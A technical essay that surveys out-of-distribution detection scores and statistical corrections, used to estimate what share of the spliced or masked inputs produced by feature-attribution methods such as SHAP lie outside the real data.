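*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the classifier's largest class probability, $\max_k p(k \mid x)$, as a detector score. A low score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

The top softmax probability, read literally, is a poor measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, because the exponentials in softmax turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Real digits usually scored higher still, so the probability was still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 0.90 for separating digits from noise.

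AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't show how many OOD inputs a given threshold catches. To measure that, papers usually set the threshold so that 5% of real inputs fail, then report the fraction of OOD inputs that pass. They call this miss rate FPR@95 because they treat "real" as the positive class, which makes an OOD input that passes a false positive. The name is confusing because "false positive" could also mean a real input flagged as OOD, and that rate is fixed here at 5%.

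Applied to the earlier census example, the score fails completely:

| Combination | In the training data? | Model output | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| married, husband | yes | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| never married, not in family | yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| married, not in family | no | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| never married, husband | no | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Married husbands get the most suspicious score, although they make up half of the real data. The model's predictions for husbands are uncertain because their incomes vary, not because the training data has too few of them. If the two impossible combinations are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

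### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, 1 in the simplest case. High energy counts as a sign of an OOD input. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a real test image and a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

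Across six foreign image datasets, the average miss rate fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. On the house numbers alone, the miss rate fell from 48% to 36% but the AUROC got slightly worse, from 0.919 to 0.910, so which detector is better can depend on the measure. Fine-tuning the network on a large set of outlier images reduced the average miss rate to 3%. The fine-tuned network is not the one being explained, but an analyst could keep it just for detection.

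The usual training losses don't fix the energy of an input, so Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs because training lowers the energy of real data. For example, logits of (3, 1) and (13, 11) give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, and therefore the same training loss, but their energies are −3.1 and −13.1. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already pointed out this spare degree of freedom and used it to build a density model into a classifier. Marín (2026) explains in *ZeroPoint* that a detection threshold on the energy therefore depends on a quantity that training never fixed, since one can add any function of the input to all the logits without changing a single prediction or the usual losses. When the score works, it is because of regularities that training happens to produce.

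The problem is worse for a yes-or-no model with a single output. Such a model in effect fixes one of its two logits at zero, so the energy reduces to $\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". For an income model, the detector would flag people with low predicted incomes. In the census example, the real never-married person would look the most unusual of the four.

### Mahalanobis distance

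The third score comes from the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. Its outputs, $u(x)$, are also called features, but they are summaries that the network has learned, not the input features that receive attribution scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian per class to these outputs. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$ over its $N_c$ training inputs, and all classes share one covariance matrix:

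$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \bigl(u(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(u(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new input is its negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that covariance:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(u(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(u(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

The elliptical 95% region for height and arm span uses the same distance, but with a single class and raw inputs instead of $u(x)$.

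For a network trained on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-positive rate, the softmax score detected 32% of house-number images and the Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Adding a small, deliberately chosen perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96%. Researchers have also used this score on LIME-style inputs, but it requires a network with hidden layers, so it can't be computed from a random forest.

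### What these scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix these detectors, because the scores don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. A score from the logits measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, while a score from the penultimate layer measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's learned features. Training a network only to separate the known classes doesn't require it to learn whether an input came from the training distribution.

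Their simplest test used a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats. Telling cats from trucks and airplanes doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

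The problem persists in networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Li and colleagues took four such networks and looked for the directions in the penultimate layer that best separated ImageNet from a given OOD dataset. They ran a principal component analysis on the features of ImageNet and OOD images together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, so the discarded directions had been obscuring a usable signal. But the best directions differed between OOD datasets. Those chosen to detect photographs of new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures, plants and animals.

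Choosing directions cannot help if the information is missing. To estimate how much was missing, they trained a linear classifier on the penultimate-layer outputs of real and OOD images. Even with the largest network, pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's error was over 5% on the new object classes. They call this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from the same outputs.

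Label uncertainty is an unreliable test for OOD images because it can be high for real images and low for OOD ones. Networks give uncertain predictions for real ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the logit scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For striped textures, the networks' confidence was as high as for real photographs. Over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

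These experiments used natural images, not masked or spliced ones, so the numbers don't carry over directly. The argument still applies, though one part of it is less damaging here. Li and colleagues stress that nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, but someone checking an attribution method knows which inputs it generates and could use them to choose the directions.

### When the explained model supplies the detector

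Using the explained model as its own detector is circular. Suppose the census model drops relationship before its last hidden layer, and outputs 0.45 for every married person and 0.05 for everyone who never married. The never-married husband then has the same outputs at that layer as real never-married people, so all three scores are the same for him as for them. SHAP with marginal sampling gives relationship an attribution of zero because the model ignores it, and for the same reason the detector cannot flag the impossible records behind that zero.

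Zero is the correct score for someone who only wants to know how the model computes its answers. If the network processes a splice exactly as it processes a real person, real data did constrain its output for the splice. But the score doesn't help someone who wants evidence from realistic people, because the detector doesn't test whether the people are realistic. In less extreme cases, the output is untested too, because the network that treats a dog as a cat was never tested on dogs.

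Such blind spots are probably common. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on a single kind of data, such as medical scans. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a network that keeps only the information needed to tell the classes apart will discard everything that marks an image as a scan. Real networks don't compress that thoroughly, but one trained on medical images still failed to flag 53% of handwritten digits at a 5% false-positive rate. Work on "neural collapse", reviewed in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), suggests a similar loss of information. As training proceeds, the penultimate-layer outputs of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means span one dimension fewer than there are classes. In a two-class income model, that would leave only a single line along which to distinguish splices from people.

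Yang and colleagues' remedy is to filter inputs first with a second network, pretrained on varied images. On its own, this network missed 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of those from unfamiliar classes in the same domain. A splice of two census records contains only census values, so it seems closer to the same-domain case. Such a filter should therefore be better at catching a photograph with a grey square than a contradictory table row.

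### A classifier trained on real and generated inputs

Li and colleagues also tried adding an "unseen" class to a network during training. They trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice. The approach works only if the OOD examples used in training resemble those that come later. An attribution method meets this condition because the same procedure generates the training examples and the later ones.

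The analyst labels real inputs 1 and generated inputs 0, and trains a classifier $h(x)$ to estimate the probability that an input is real. Let $p$ be the density of real inputs, $q$ the density of generated ones, and $\pi$ the fraction of real inputs in the training mix. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier is

$$h(x) = \frac{\pi\,p(x)}{\pi\,p(x) + (1-\pi)\,q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

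*Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (2024) gives the version for equal samples, where the last factor is 1, and *E-valuator* (2025) includes the correction for unequal ones. With 50,000 real records and the 207,000 splices used for one Kernel SHAP explanation, an output of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8, so the record is more typical of the real data than of the splices, even though the classifier classifies it as generated.

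Suppose height and arm span have a correlation of 0.9 in real people, and shuffling removes it by pairing one person's height with another's arm span. The best classifier trained on equal numbers of real and shuffled pairs gives someone two standard deviations above average on both measurements a 0.94 probability of being real. It gives a probability of 0.0003 to a shuffled pair with height one standard deviation above average and arm span one below.

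The ratio compares the density of real inputs, $p$, with the density of generated ones, $q$. It can be low because real inputs are rare at that point, or because the attribution method generates unusually many inputs there. The earlier batch of a thousand average people would get low ratios for the second reason. If $q$ is known, multiplying it by the ratio recovers $p$. This is feasible when the method shuffles every column independently, because $q$ is then the product of single-column densities, which are easy to estimate. Otherwise, the classifier has to be judged against one way of generating inputs, and a new sampler needs a new classifier.

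The estimate also deteriorates when real and generated inputs are very different. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density chasm. The classifier is almost always right, so the training loss is nearly the same whether the ratio is a thousandth or a billionth. They see this when the average log ratio over real inputs exceeds about 20. In their toy problem, reducing the error by a constant amount required multiplying the sample size. The average log ratio is 0.83 for the shuffled arm spans, but about 42 for a table with 50 such pairs. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that estimates can be poor even when the average log ratio is only 9, as it is for two round Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3).

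Rhodes and colleagues solve this by building a chain of intermediate datasets, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplying the results. One way to build the chain is to replace more and more features of a real input, which also produces splices. The extra work may be unnecessary if the goal is only to flag inputs, since a splice with a ratio of a billionth fails any sensible threshold even if the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand.

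### The classifier two-sample test

The same classifier can test whether real and generated inputs differ as batches. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Pool equal numbers of real and generated inputs, with their labels.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
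5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the real and generated distributions are identical, a classifier's accuracy on $n$ test inputs is approximately Gaussian with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, the test detects the difference about 35% of the time with 1,000 test inputs and 99% of the time with 10,000.

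Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that comparing real pairs with shuffled pairs tests whether two variables are independent. Permutation importance shuffles data in the same way, so comparing its output with the real data tests whether the shuffled feature is independent of all the others, which is the only case where shuffling does no harm.

The variance formula assumes that the test inputs are independent. The thousands of splices used to explain one prediction are not, because they all share values with the same record. Using one splice per record avoids this dependence. Keeping each record and its splice on the same side of the train-test split prevents the classifier from using their overlap.

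*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes two other weaknesses of the test. It uses part of the sample for training, which leaves less for testing, and accuracy is a coarse statistic because it records only whether each input was classified correctly. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) replaces accuracy with the classifier's estimated probabilities, which retains more information and approximates a likelihood-ratio test.

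### Reading high and low accuracy

High accuracy shows that the real and generated distributions differ, but not that any generated input lies outside the support of the real data. In the census example, shuffling marital status makes half of the generated records impossible, and the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time. In the Gaussian example, shuffling arm spans makes none of the generated records impossible, yet the best possible accuracy is about 76%.

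Accuracy can be much higher even when few generated inputs fall outside the 95% reference region. Suppose a generator reproduces 400 independent Gaussian features perfectly, except that it shifts each one by a fifth of a standard deviation. Together, these shifts allow the best classifier to label 98% of inputs correctly. Only about 14% of generated inputs fall outside the region, compared with 5% of real ones.

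The classifier may also rely on a trivial difference between real and generated inputs. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to grade image generators this way, the classifier was nearly perfect against all of them, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. They got more useful results by running the test on the outputs of a network pretrained on ImageNet, although this reintroduces the blind spots of a trained network. Masked inputs have the same problem more obviously. If every masked pixel is the same shade of grey, a classifier can identify masked inputs by that shade alone.

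In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) found both trivial and serious faults in synthetic census records. Some records had fractional education levels, while the real data contain only whole numbers. Another record was for a 17-year-old who had left school after seventh or eighth grade, and the classifier gave it a 4% chance of being real. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds have that level of education, which is more typical of older generations. The second kind of fault is the one that matters for a splice, but the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show which kind it detected.

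Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may just be weak. Given raw heights and arm spans, logistic regression tells the shuffled data from the real data with only 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, when 76% is possible. It fails because each column on its own has the same distribution in both. Kapar and colleagues compared logistic regression, random forests and tuned XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, on data from six generators and eleven datasets. XGBoost consistently performed best, so it is a sensible default for tables.

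Even the best possible classifier can have low accuracy when some generated inputs are impossible. If 2% of the generated inputs are impossible and the rest are indistinguishable from real data, the best achievable accuracy is 51%. An analyst who gets accuracy near 50% should look at the inputs with the lowest values of $h(x)$, and also run the classifier on a comparison with a known answer, such as real records against copies with a few impossible combinations planted.

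## How is the out-of-distribution share estimated?

The fraction of generated inputs that a detector flags is only a first estimate of the OOD share, because detectors flag some inputs that resemble the training data and miss some that don't. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here too.

### Correcting the flagged fraction

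Let $q$ be the flagged fraction, $r$ the OOD share, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the detection rate, meaning the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The flagged inputs consist of the OOD inputs it catches and the others it flags by mistake, so

$$q = b\,r + a\,(1-r), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \frac{q-a}{b-a}.$$

If a detector flags 62% of splices and 5% of held-out real records, and catches 90% of OOD inputs, the estimated OOD share of the splices is (0.62 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.67.

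Held-out records are enough to measure $a$, but the analyst often doesn't know $b$. Since $b$ can't exceed 1, and a lower $b$ implies a higher share, there is still a lower bound:

$$r \ge \frac{q-a}{1-a}.$$

In the example, the bound is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula fails if $a = b$, because a detector that flags both kinds of input equally often gives no information about the share. It can also give a share below 0 or above 1. If the result is far outside that range, the assumed error rates don't apply to these inputs.

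The correction counts every flagged real input as a mistake. This is appropriate when the reference region contains practically all real data, as with the combinations of marital status and relationship that occur in the census. If the region instead holds 95% of real data by design and its boundary is known exactly, the fraction outside it needs no correction, and the baseline for comparison is the 5% of real inputs that also lie outside.

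### Finding the detection rate

An analyst can measure $b$ by planting inputs known to be impossible and counting how many the detector flags. The result depends on which inputs are planted, because a detector that catches every adult recorded as three metres tall may miss most husbands recorded as never married.

Detection rates can differ a lot even on the same outliers. In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) simulated data with ten features and two known classes. A third of the test inputs were outliers, shifted by three standard deviations in one feature. The three detectors they compared accepted about 95% of each class, but flagged 46%, 20% and 84% of the outliers. If each flagged 5% of real inputs, the lower bounds on the share would be 14%, 5% and 28%, while the true share is 33%. So the bound doesn't overstate the share but can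 be far below it, and a low bound is not evidence that the true share is low.

Guan and Tibshirani also estimate $r$ and $b$ without any labelled outliers. They assume that outliers never fall where real data are densest. With a single class of real data, the method works like this:

1. Pick a dense area that holds 80% of real inputs.
2. Count the generated inputs in it, say 26.4%.
3. Attribute all of these to the part of the batch that resembles real data. That part then makes up 0.264/0.8 = 33% of the batch, so $r$ = 0.67.
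4. Solve the first equation for $b$, which with $q$ = 0.62 and $a$ = 0.05 gives 0.90.

In a test on handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 in the training data and 0 to 9 in the test data, the estimated detection rates came reasonably close to the true ones. Masked inputs are a harder case because a record with every feature at its mean lies in the densest area, so the method would count it as real.

### When the false-positive rate doesn't carry over

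The correction also assumes that the detector flags generated inputs inside the region at the same rate as real ones. It can flag splices more often, because those that stay inside the region are often close to its edge, where an imperfect detector makes more mistakes. If the detector flags 20% of such splices instead of 5%, the corrected share in the first example falls from 0.67 to 0.60 and the lower bound falls from 0.60 to 0.53, so the original lower bound was too high.

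Masking can violate it in the other direction. A density detector would flag almost none of the half-masked records described earlier, so the formula would give a share of about −0.06.

### One share for each input and coalition

The same sampler can produce very different shares for different people. In the earlier example, height and arm span are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9, and the 95% region is a narrow ellipse. Suppose a method keeps a person's height $x$ and draws the arm span $y$ from the whole population. The ellipse can be rewritten as

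$$x^2 + \frac{(y-0.9x)^2}{0.19} \le 5.99,$$

so the splice is inside only if $y$ is within $\sqrt{0.19\,(5.99-x^2)}$ of $0.9x$. For a height two standard deviations above average, $y$ has to be between about 1.18 and 2.42, and only 11% of the population has such an arm span. For an average height, the limits are −1.07 and 1.07, which covers 71%.

| Height kept (standard deviations above average) | Splices outside the region | Real people of that height outside the region |
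|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 89% | 16% |

The earlier figure of 46% is an average over everyone. It doesn't match the share for either the average person or the tall one, so each explanation should be reported with its own share.

The last column shows another problem with the correction. The false-positive rate is 5% overall but 16% among people of the tallest height shown. A sampler that drew perfectly realistic arm spans for them would still have 16% of its inputs outside, and the lower-bound formula with $a$ = 0.05 would report a share of 11% when the true share is zero. Real records that resemble the explained one in the features the method keeps give a better baseline, if there are enough of them.

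The share also depends on how many features the method keeps. For example, suppose there are 12 standard Gaussian features, every pair has a correlation of 0.9, and two random records are spliced as in SHAP with marginal sampling. About 46% of the splices are outside the 95% region when one feature comes from one record and eleven from the other, and about 67% are when six come from each. When all twelve come from the same record, 5% are outside.

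Kernel SHAP gives these coalitions very unequal weights. Those with one or eleven members are only 24 of the 4,094 coalitions that mix two records, but they have 36% of the regression weight. Counting every coalition equally gives an OOD share of about 66%, while using the method's own weights gives about 57%. If $w_j$ is the weight of generated input $j$ and $F_j$ is 1 when the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, the weighted flagged fraction is

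$$q_w = \frac{\sum_j w_j F_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weighted share measures how much of the evidence behind the scores is out of distribution. Permutation importance counts every shuffled record equally, so its weighted and unweighted shares are the same.

### Error bars

The corrected share inherits the uncertainty of all three rates. If they come from $n$ independent generated inputs, $n_a$ held-out real records and $n_b$ planted OOD inputs, the variance is approximately

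$$\frac{1}{(b-a)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{r^2\,b(1-b)}{n_b} + \frac{(1-r)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_a}\right].$$

In the first example, 2,000 splices, 2,000 real records and 200 planted inputs give a standard error of about 0.02, so the estimated share is 0.67, give or take 0.04. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the 200 planted inputs, so generating more splices would barely reduce the standard error.

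A small validation sample can make the corrected estimate very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV survey of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 5.3% of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen originally proposed relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. A bootstrap is an alternative, provided it resamples the validation data as well as the main sample.

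The variance formula assumes that the generated inputs are independent, but splices of the same person are not. Suppose an analyst explains predictions for 50 random people from the height example, with 2,000 splices each. The formula gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points for the 100,000 splices. But the share varies between people with a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the real standard error is 19/√50, or 2.7 points. The 100,000 splices therefore give about the same precision as 350 independent ones. The simple fix is to compute one share per person and treat those 50 shares as the data.

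A single explanation involves no variation between people, but reusing the background data has a similar effect. If all splices draw on the same 100 background rows, the 89% for the tall person has a standard error of about 3 points, however often the software reuses those rows. A bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples whole rows rather than individual splices.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any detector's score into a statement about how rare that score is among real inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a score $s$ that is low for unusual inputs and compare a new input $x$ with $n$ held-out real ones:

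$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 99 of 1,999 held-out records score no higher than a splice, the splice's p-value is (99 + 1)/(1,999 + 1) = 0.05. Flagging inputs with p-values of at most 0.05 is equivalent to using the earlier quantile threshold. On average, this wrongly flags at most 5% of new real inputs, whatever the data distribution.

*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states two conditions for the guarantee: the score must not have been trained on the held-out records or the new input, and these must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A classifier trained to separate real inputs from splices therefore needs fresh splices for the test. The held-out records must also be free of outliers, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers make the p-values too large.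 If 40 of 2,000 held-out records are miscoded and have the lowest scores, a threshold at the 100th-lowest score flags only 60 of the 1,960 good records, or 3%. It will also miss some splices that it would otherwise catch.

The average is over repeated draws of the held-out records, but an analyst has only one such set. If the scores are continuous, the true false-positive rate for a set of $n$ records at threshold $\alpha$ is a draw from a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. Bates and colleagues note that with 100 records and a 10% threshold, there is a real chance that this rate exceeds 15%. They offer stricter p-values that hold at every threshold simultaneously for a chosen fraction of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out records, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer OOD inputs.

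All the p-values are computed from the same held-out records, so they are correlated, which makes some common tests unreliable. Fisher's method, for example, combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as held-out records, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%. The formula behind that figure gives a rate of about 44% for 207,000 splices and 2,000 records, even if the splices are otherwise independent.

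To estimate the share from p-values, one can use a method by John Storey that Bates and colleagues apply to outlier detection. Real inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while OOD inputs mostly have small ones. The number above some cut-off $\lambda$ therefore indicates how many of the $m$ generated inputs resemble real data:

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{j : p_j > \lambda\}}{m\,(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \hat r = 1 - \hat\pi_0.$$

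Apart from the added 1, this is the earlier lower bound with $a = \lambda$. If 62% of 2,000 splices have p-values of at most 0.05, the estimate at that cut-off is 0.60. If 330 of them have p-values above 0.5, the estimate at $\lambda$ = 0.5 is 0.67. The estimate at the higher cut-off includes OOD inputs that looked only slightly unusual, but it is noisier because fewer p-values lie above the cut-off.

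Masked inputs can push the estimated fraction resembling real data above 100%. The half-masked records with 100 features all have p-values near 1, so at $\lambda$ = 0.5 the estimate is 200%. The problem is easy to see in a histogram of the p-values, because they cluster near 1.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) provides a confidence bound on the number of outliers instead of an estimate. The method tests whether subsets of the batch contain any outliers. If the largest subset in which it detects none has 900 of the 2,000 inputs, then at least 1,100 inputs are outliers, at the chosen confidence level. The bounds hold for all subsets simultaneously, so an analyst can look at each coalition size separately without weakening the guarantee. They require a valid test for each subset, which is a reason to use one splice per real record.

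### Mixture proportion estimation

A more general approach drops the detector and treats the generated inputs as a mixture. Let $F$ be their distribution, $H$ the distribution of real inputs and $G$ that of everything else:

$$F = (1-\nu)\,G + \nu H.$$

Mixture proportion estimation is the problem of finding $\nu$ from samples of $F$ and $H$, with no sample of $G$. The OOD share would then be $1-\nu$.

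The trouble is that the data don't determine $\nu$. As Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, point out, one can always move some of $H$ into the unknown component. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $\nu$,

$$F = (1-\nu+\delta)\,G' + (\nu-\delta)\,H, \qquad G' = \frac{(1-\nu)\,G + \delta H}{1-\nu+\delta}.$$

In the census example, shuffling marital status produces all four combinations equally often, and two of them are impossible. The batch could be half real data and half impossible records. It could also be 40% real data and 60% data from a source that produces impossible records five times out of six and records like the real ones otherwise. Both mixtures produce the same proportions of records, so a larger sample can't show which is correct. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020)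 goes through the same algebra.

The usual solution is to assume that $G$ contains no portion of $H$, a condition called irreducibility. This selects the largest possible $\nu$, and so the smallest OOD share that fits the data. In Sanderson and Scott's formula, if $F$ and $H$ have densities $f$ and $h$, the largest $\nu$ is the lowest value of $f(x)/h(x)$, ignoring sets of probability zero. In the census example, each real combination makes up 25% of the shuffled records and 50% of the real ones, so the ratio is 0.5 and the estimated OOD share is 50%, which is correct.

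For shuffled heights and arm spans, the OOD share is 100%, although only 46% of the shuffled pairs lie outside the 95% region. For a person $t$ standard deviations above average on both, the ratio is $0.436\,e^{-0.474t^2}$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows, so the largest $\nu$ is 0. The result is correct because very tall people with matching arm spans are so much rarer in the shuffled data that the batch can't contain even a small complete copy of the real population. Mixture proportion estimation measures how much of a complete copy the batch contains, which is a stricter standard than lying in a well-covered region.

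The standard cannot be used for a single explanation. If all the splices keep a height of exactly 2, they contain no copy of the full population, so the estimated out-of-distribution share is 100% even if every arm span is realistic. The method therefore needs a batch that covers many explained inputs.

Estimation is hard even where irreducibility holds. The lowest value of a ratio depends on the regions where generated inputs are rarest, which have the least data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that in the worst case every estimator converges arbitrarily slowly. Where irreducibility fails, standard estimates converge to the wrong value. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) lists applications where this happens and offers a correction under a weaker condition, but some condition on $G$ remains necessary. For attribution methods, I would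 trust a flagged fraction with a known baseline more than an estimated $\nu$.

### One minus precision

Precision, a measure of realism used by researchers who build generative models, is the fraction of generated inputs that fall within the real data. One minus precision therefore estimates the OOD share.

In one version, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) draw a ball around each real record that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A generated input counts as realistic if it falls in at least one ball. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that an isolated real record gets a large ball because its neighbours are far away. Many unrealistic inputs can fall inside it, so the estimated OOD share is too low.

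Their alternative, density, counts how many balls contain each generated input:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{i : Y_j \text{ lies in the ball around } X_i\},$$

where the $Y_j$ are the $M$ generated inputs and the $X_i$ are the real ones. In one of their illustrations, with generated inputs crowded around a real outlier, precision is 100% and density is 60%. If the real and generated distributions are identical, the expected density is exactly 1, regardless of the number of features. But density can exceed 1 when generated inputs crowd into the densest areas, so one minus density is not a share and can be negative.

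The α-precision of Alaa and colleagues is closest to the definition of an OOD share. It is the probability $P_\alpha$ that a generated input falls in the smallest region holding a fraction α of real data. One minus $P_{0.95}$ is the fraction of generated inputs outside the 95% region, which was 89% for the tall person's splices. Alaa and colleagues estimate the region by training a neural network to map real inputs into a compact ball, then setting the radius so that a fraction α of the real inputs lies inside.

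They also summarise the whole curve in a single number, the integrated α-precision:

$$IP = 1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\,d\alpha.$$

$IP$ equals 1 if $P_\alpha = \alpha$ throughout, but a low value doesn't imply a high OOD share. $IP$ is 0 if every generated input lies outside the data, because $P_\alpha$ is then 0 up to α = 1. It is also 0 if every generated input sits at the exact centre, where none is OOD, because $P_\alpha$ is then 1 for every positive α. The $P_\alpha$ curve distinguishes the two cases, and a $P_\alpha$ well above α is a sign that masked inputs look too typical.

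Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *TopP&R*, replace the balls with a kernel density estimate and use a bootstrap to set the density below which data can't be distinguished from noise. They prove that the resulting precision converges to the right value even if some of the data is corrupted, as long as the corrupted fraction is small and shrinks as the sample grows. In their tests, it stayed relatively stable until noise made up 15% of the data. However, TopP&R treats generated inputs that are isolated from other generated inputs as noise and leaves them out. That makes sense for grading an image generator, but it could exclude a few scattered, impossible splices from the out-of-distribution count.

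### Sanity checks that the metrics failed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current metrics of this kind are flawed. They tested six precision-type metrics, including nearest-neighbour precision, density and integrated α-precision, on simple artificial data where the right behaviour is known. Each metric failed 12 to 20 of the 30 criteria, and density failed the fewest. They left out TopP&R because it didn't finish within 30 minutes on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in two dimensions.

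The most worrying failure for splices occurred when the real and generated data were Gaussians that differed in only one feature, by six standard deviations, while the number of identical features rose to 1,000. The two sets hardly overlap, so precision should be near zero, but none of the six metrics behaved correctly throughout. This is because most of them rely on plain Euclidean distance, and the shifted feature adds only 36 to a squared distance that averages about 2,000 and varies by about 90 from pair to pair. A splice with one contradictory pair among many columns is at least as hard to detect.

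In a second check, which directly resembles estimating an OOD share, the real and generated data filled two cubes that overlapped in 20% of their volume, so the correct precision was 0.2 and the correct OOD share was 80%. None of the metrics got close to 0.2 in every setting. When both samples grew together, the values were still changing beyond 1,000 points, and many were still changing near 10,000. Two analysts with different amounts of data could therefore report different shares for the same sampler.

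The third concerns masked inputs. Räisä and colleagues placed the real data on the surface of a sphere and the generated data on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre, so the two never touched. In high dimensions, many metrics detected the separation in only one of the two cases. Only integrated α-precision and a symmetric version of nearest-neighbour precision showed the right overall pattern. Masking moves records inwards, much as using a smaller sphere does for the generated data.

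These criteria are strict because a metric had to pass in every dimension tested, often 1, 8 and 64. A failure in 64 dimensions therefore counts even if the metric would work on a table with eight columns. But the paper's main warning, that no metric is suitable for absolute judgements, still applies because an OOD share is an absolute judgement. With 64 features, even a perfect generator gets an integrated α-precision of only about 0.5, which would indicate poor data if there were fewer features.

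Nearest-neighbour precision is a detector, so a baseline can partly correct this problem. Suppose 80% of splices fall outside every ball, but so do 30% of held-out real records. The corrected lower bound is (0.80 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.71, not 0.80. The analyst can test the whole procedure by mixing held-out real records with known impossible ones, for example in a ratio of seven to three, and checking whether the estimate is close to 30%.

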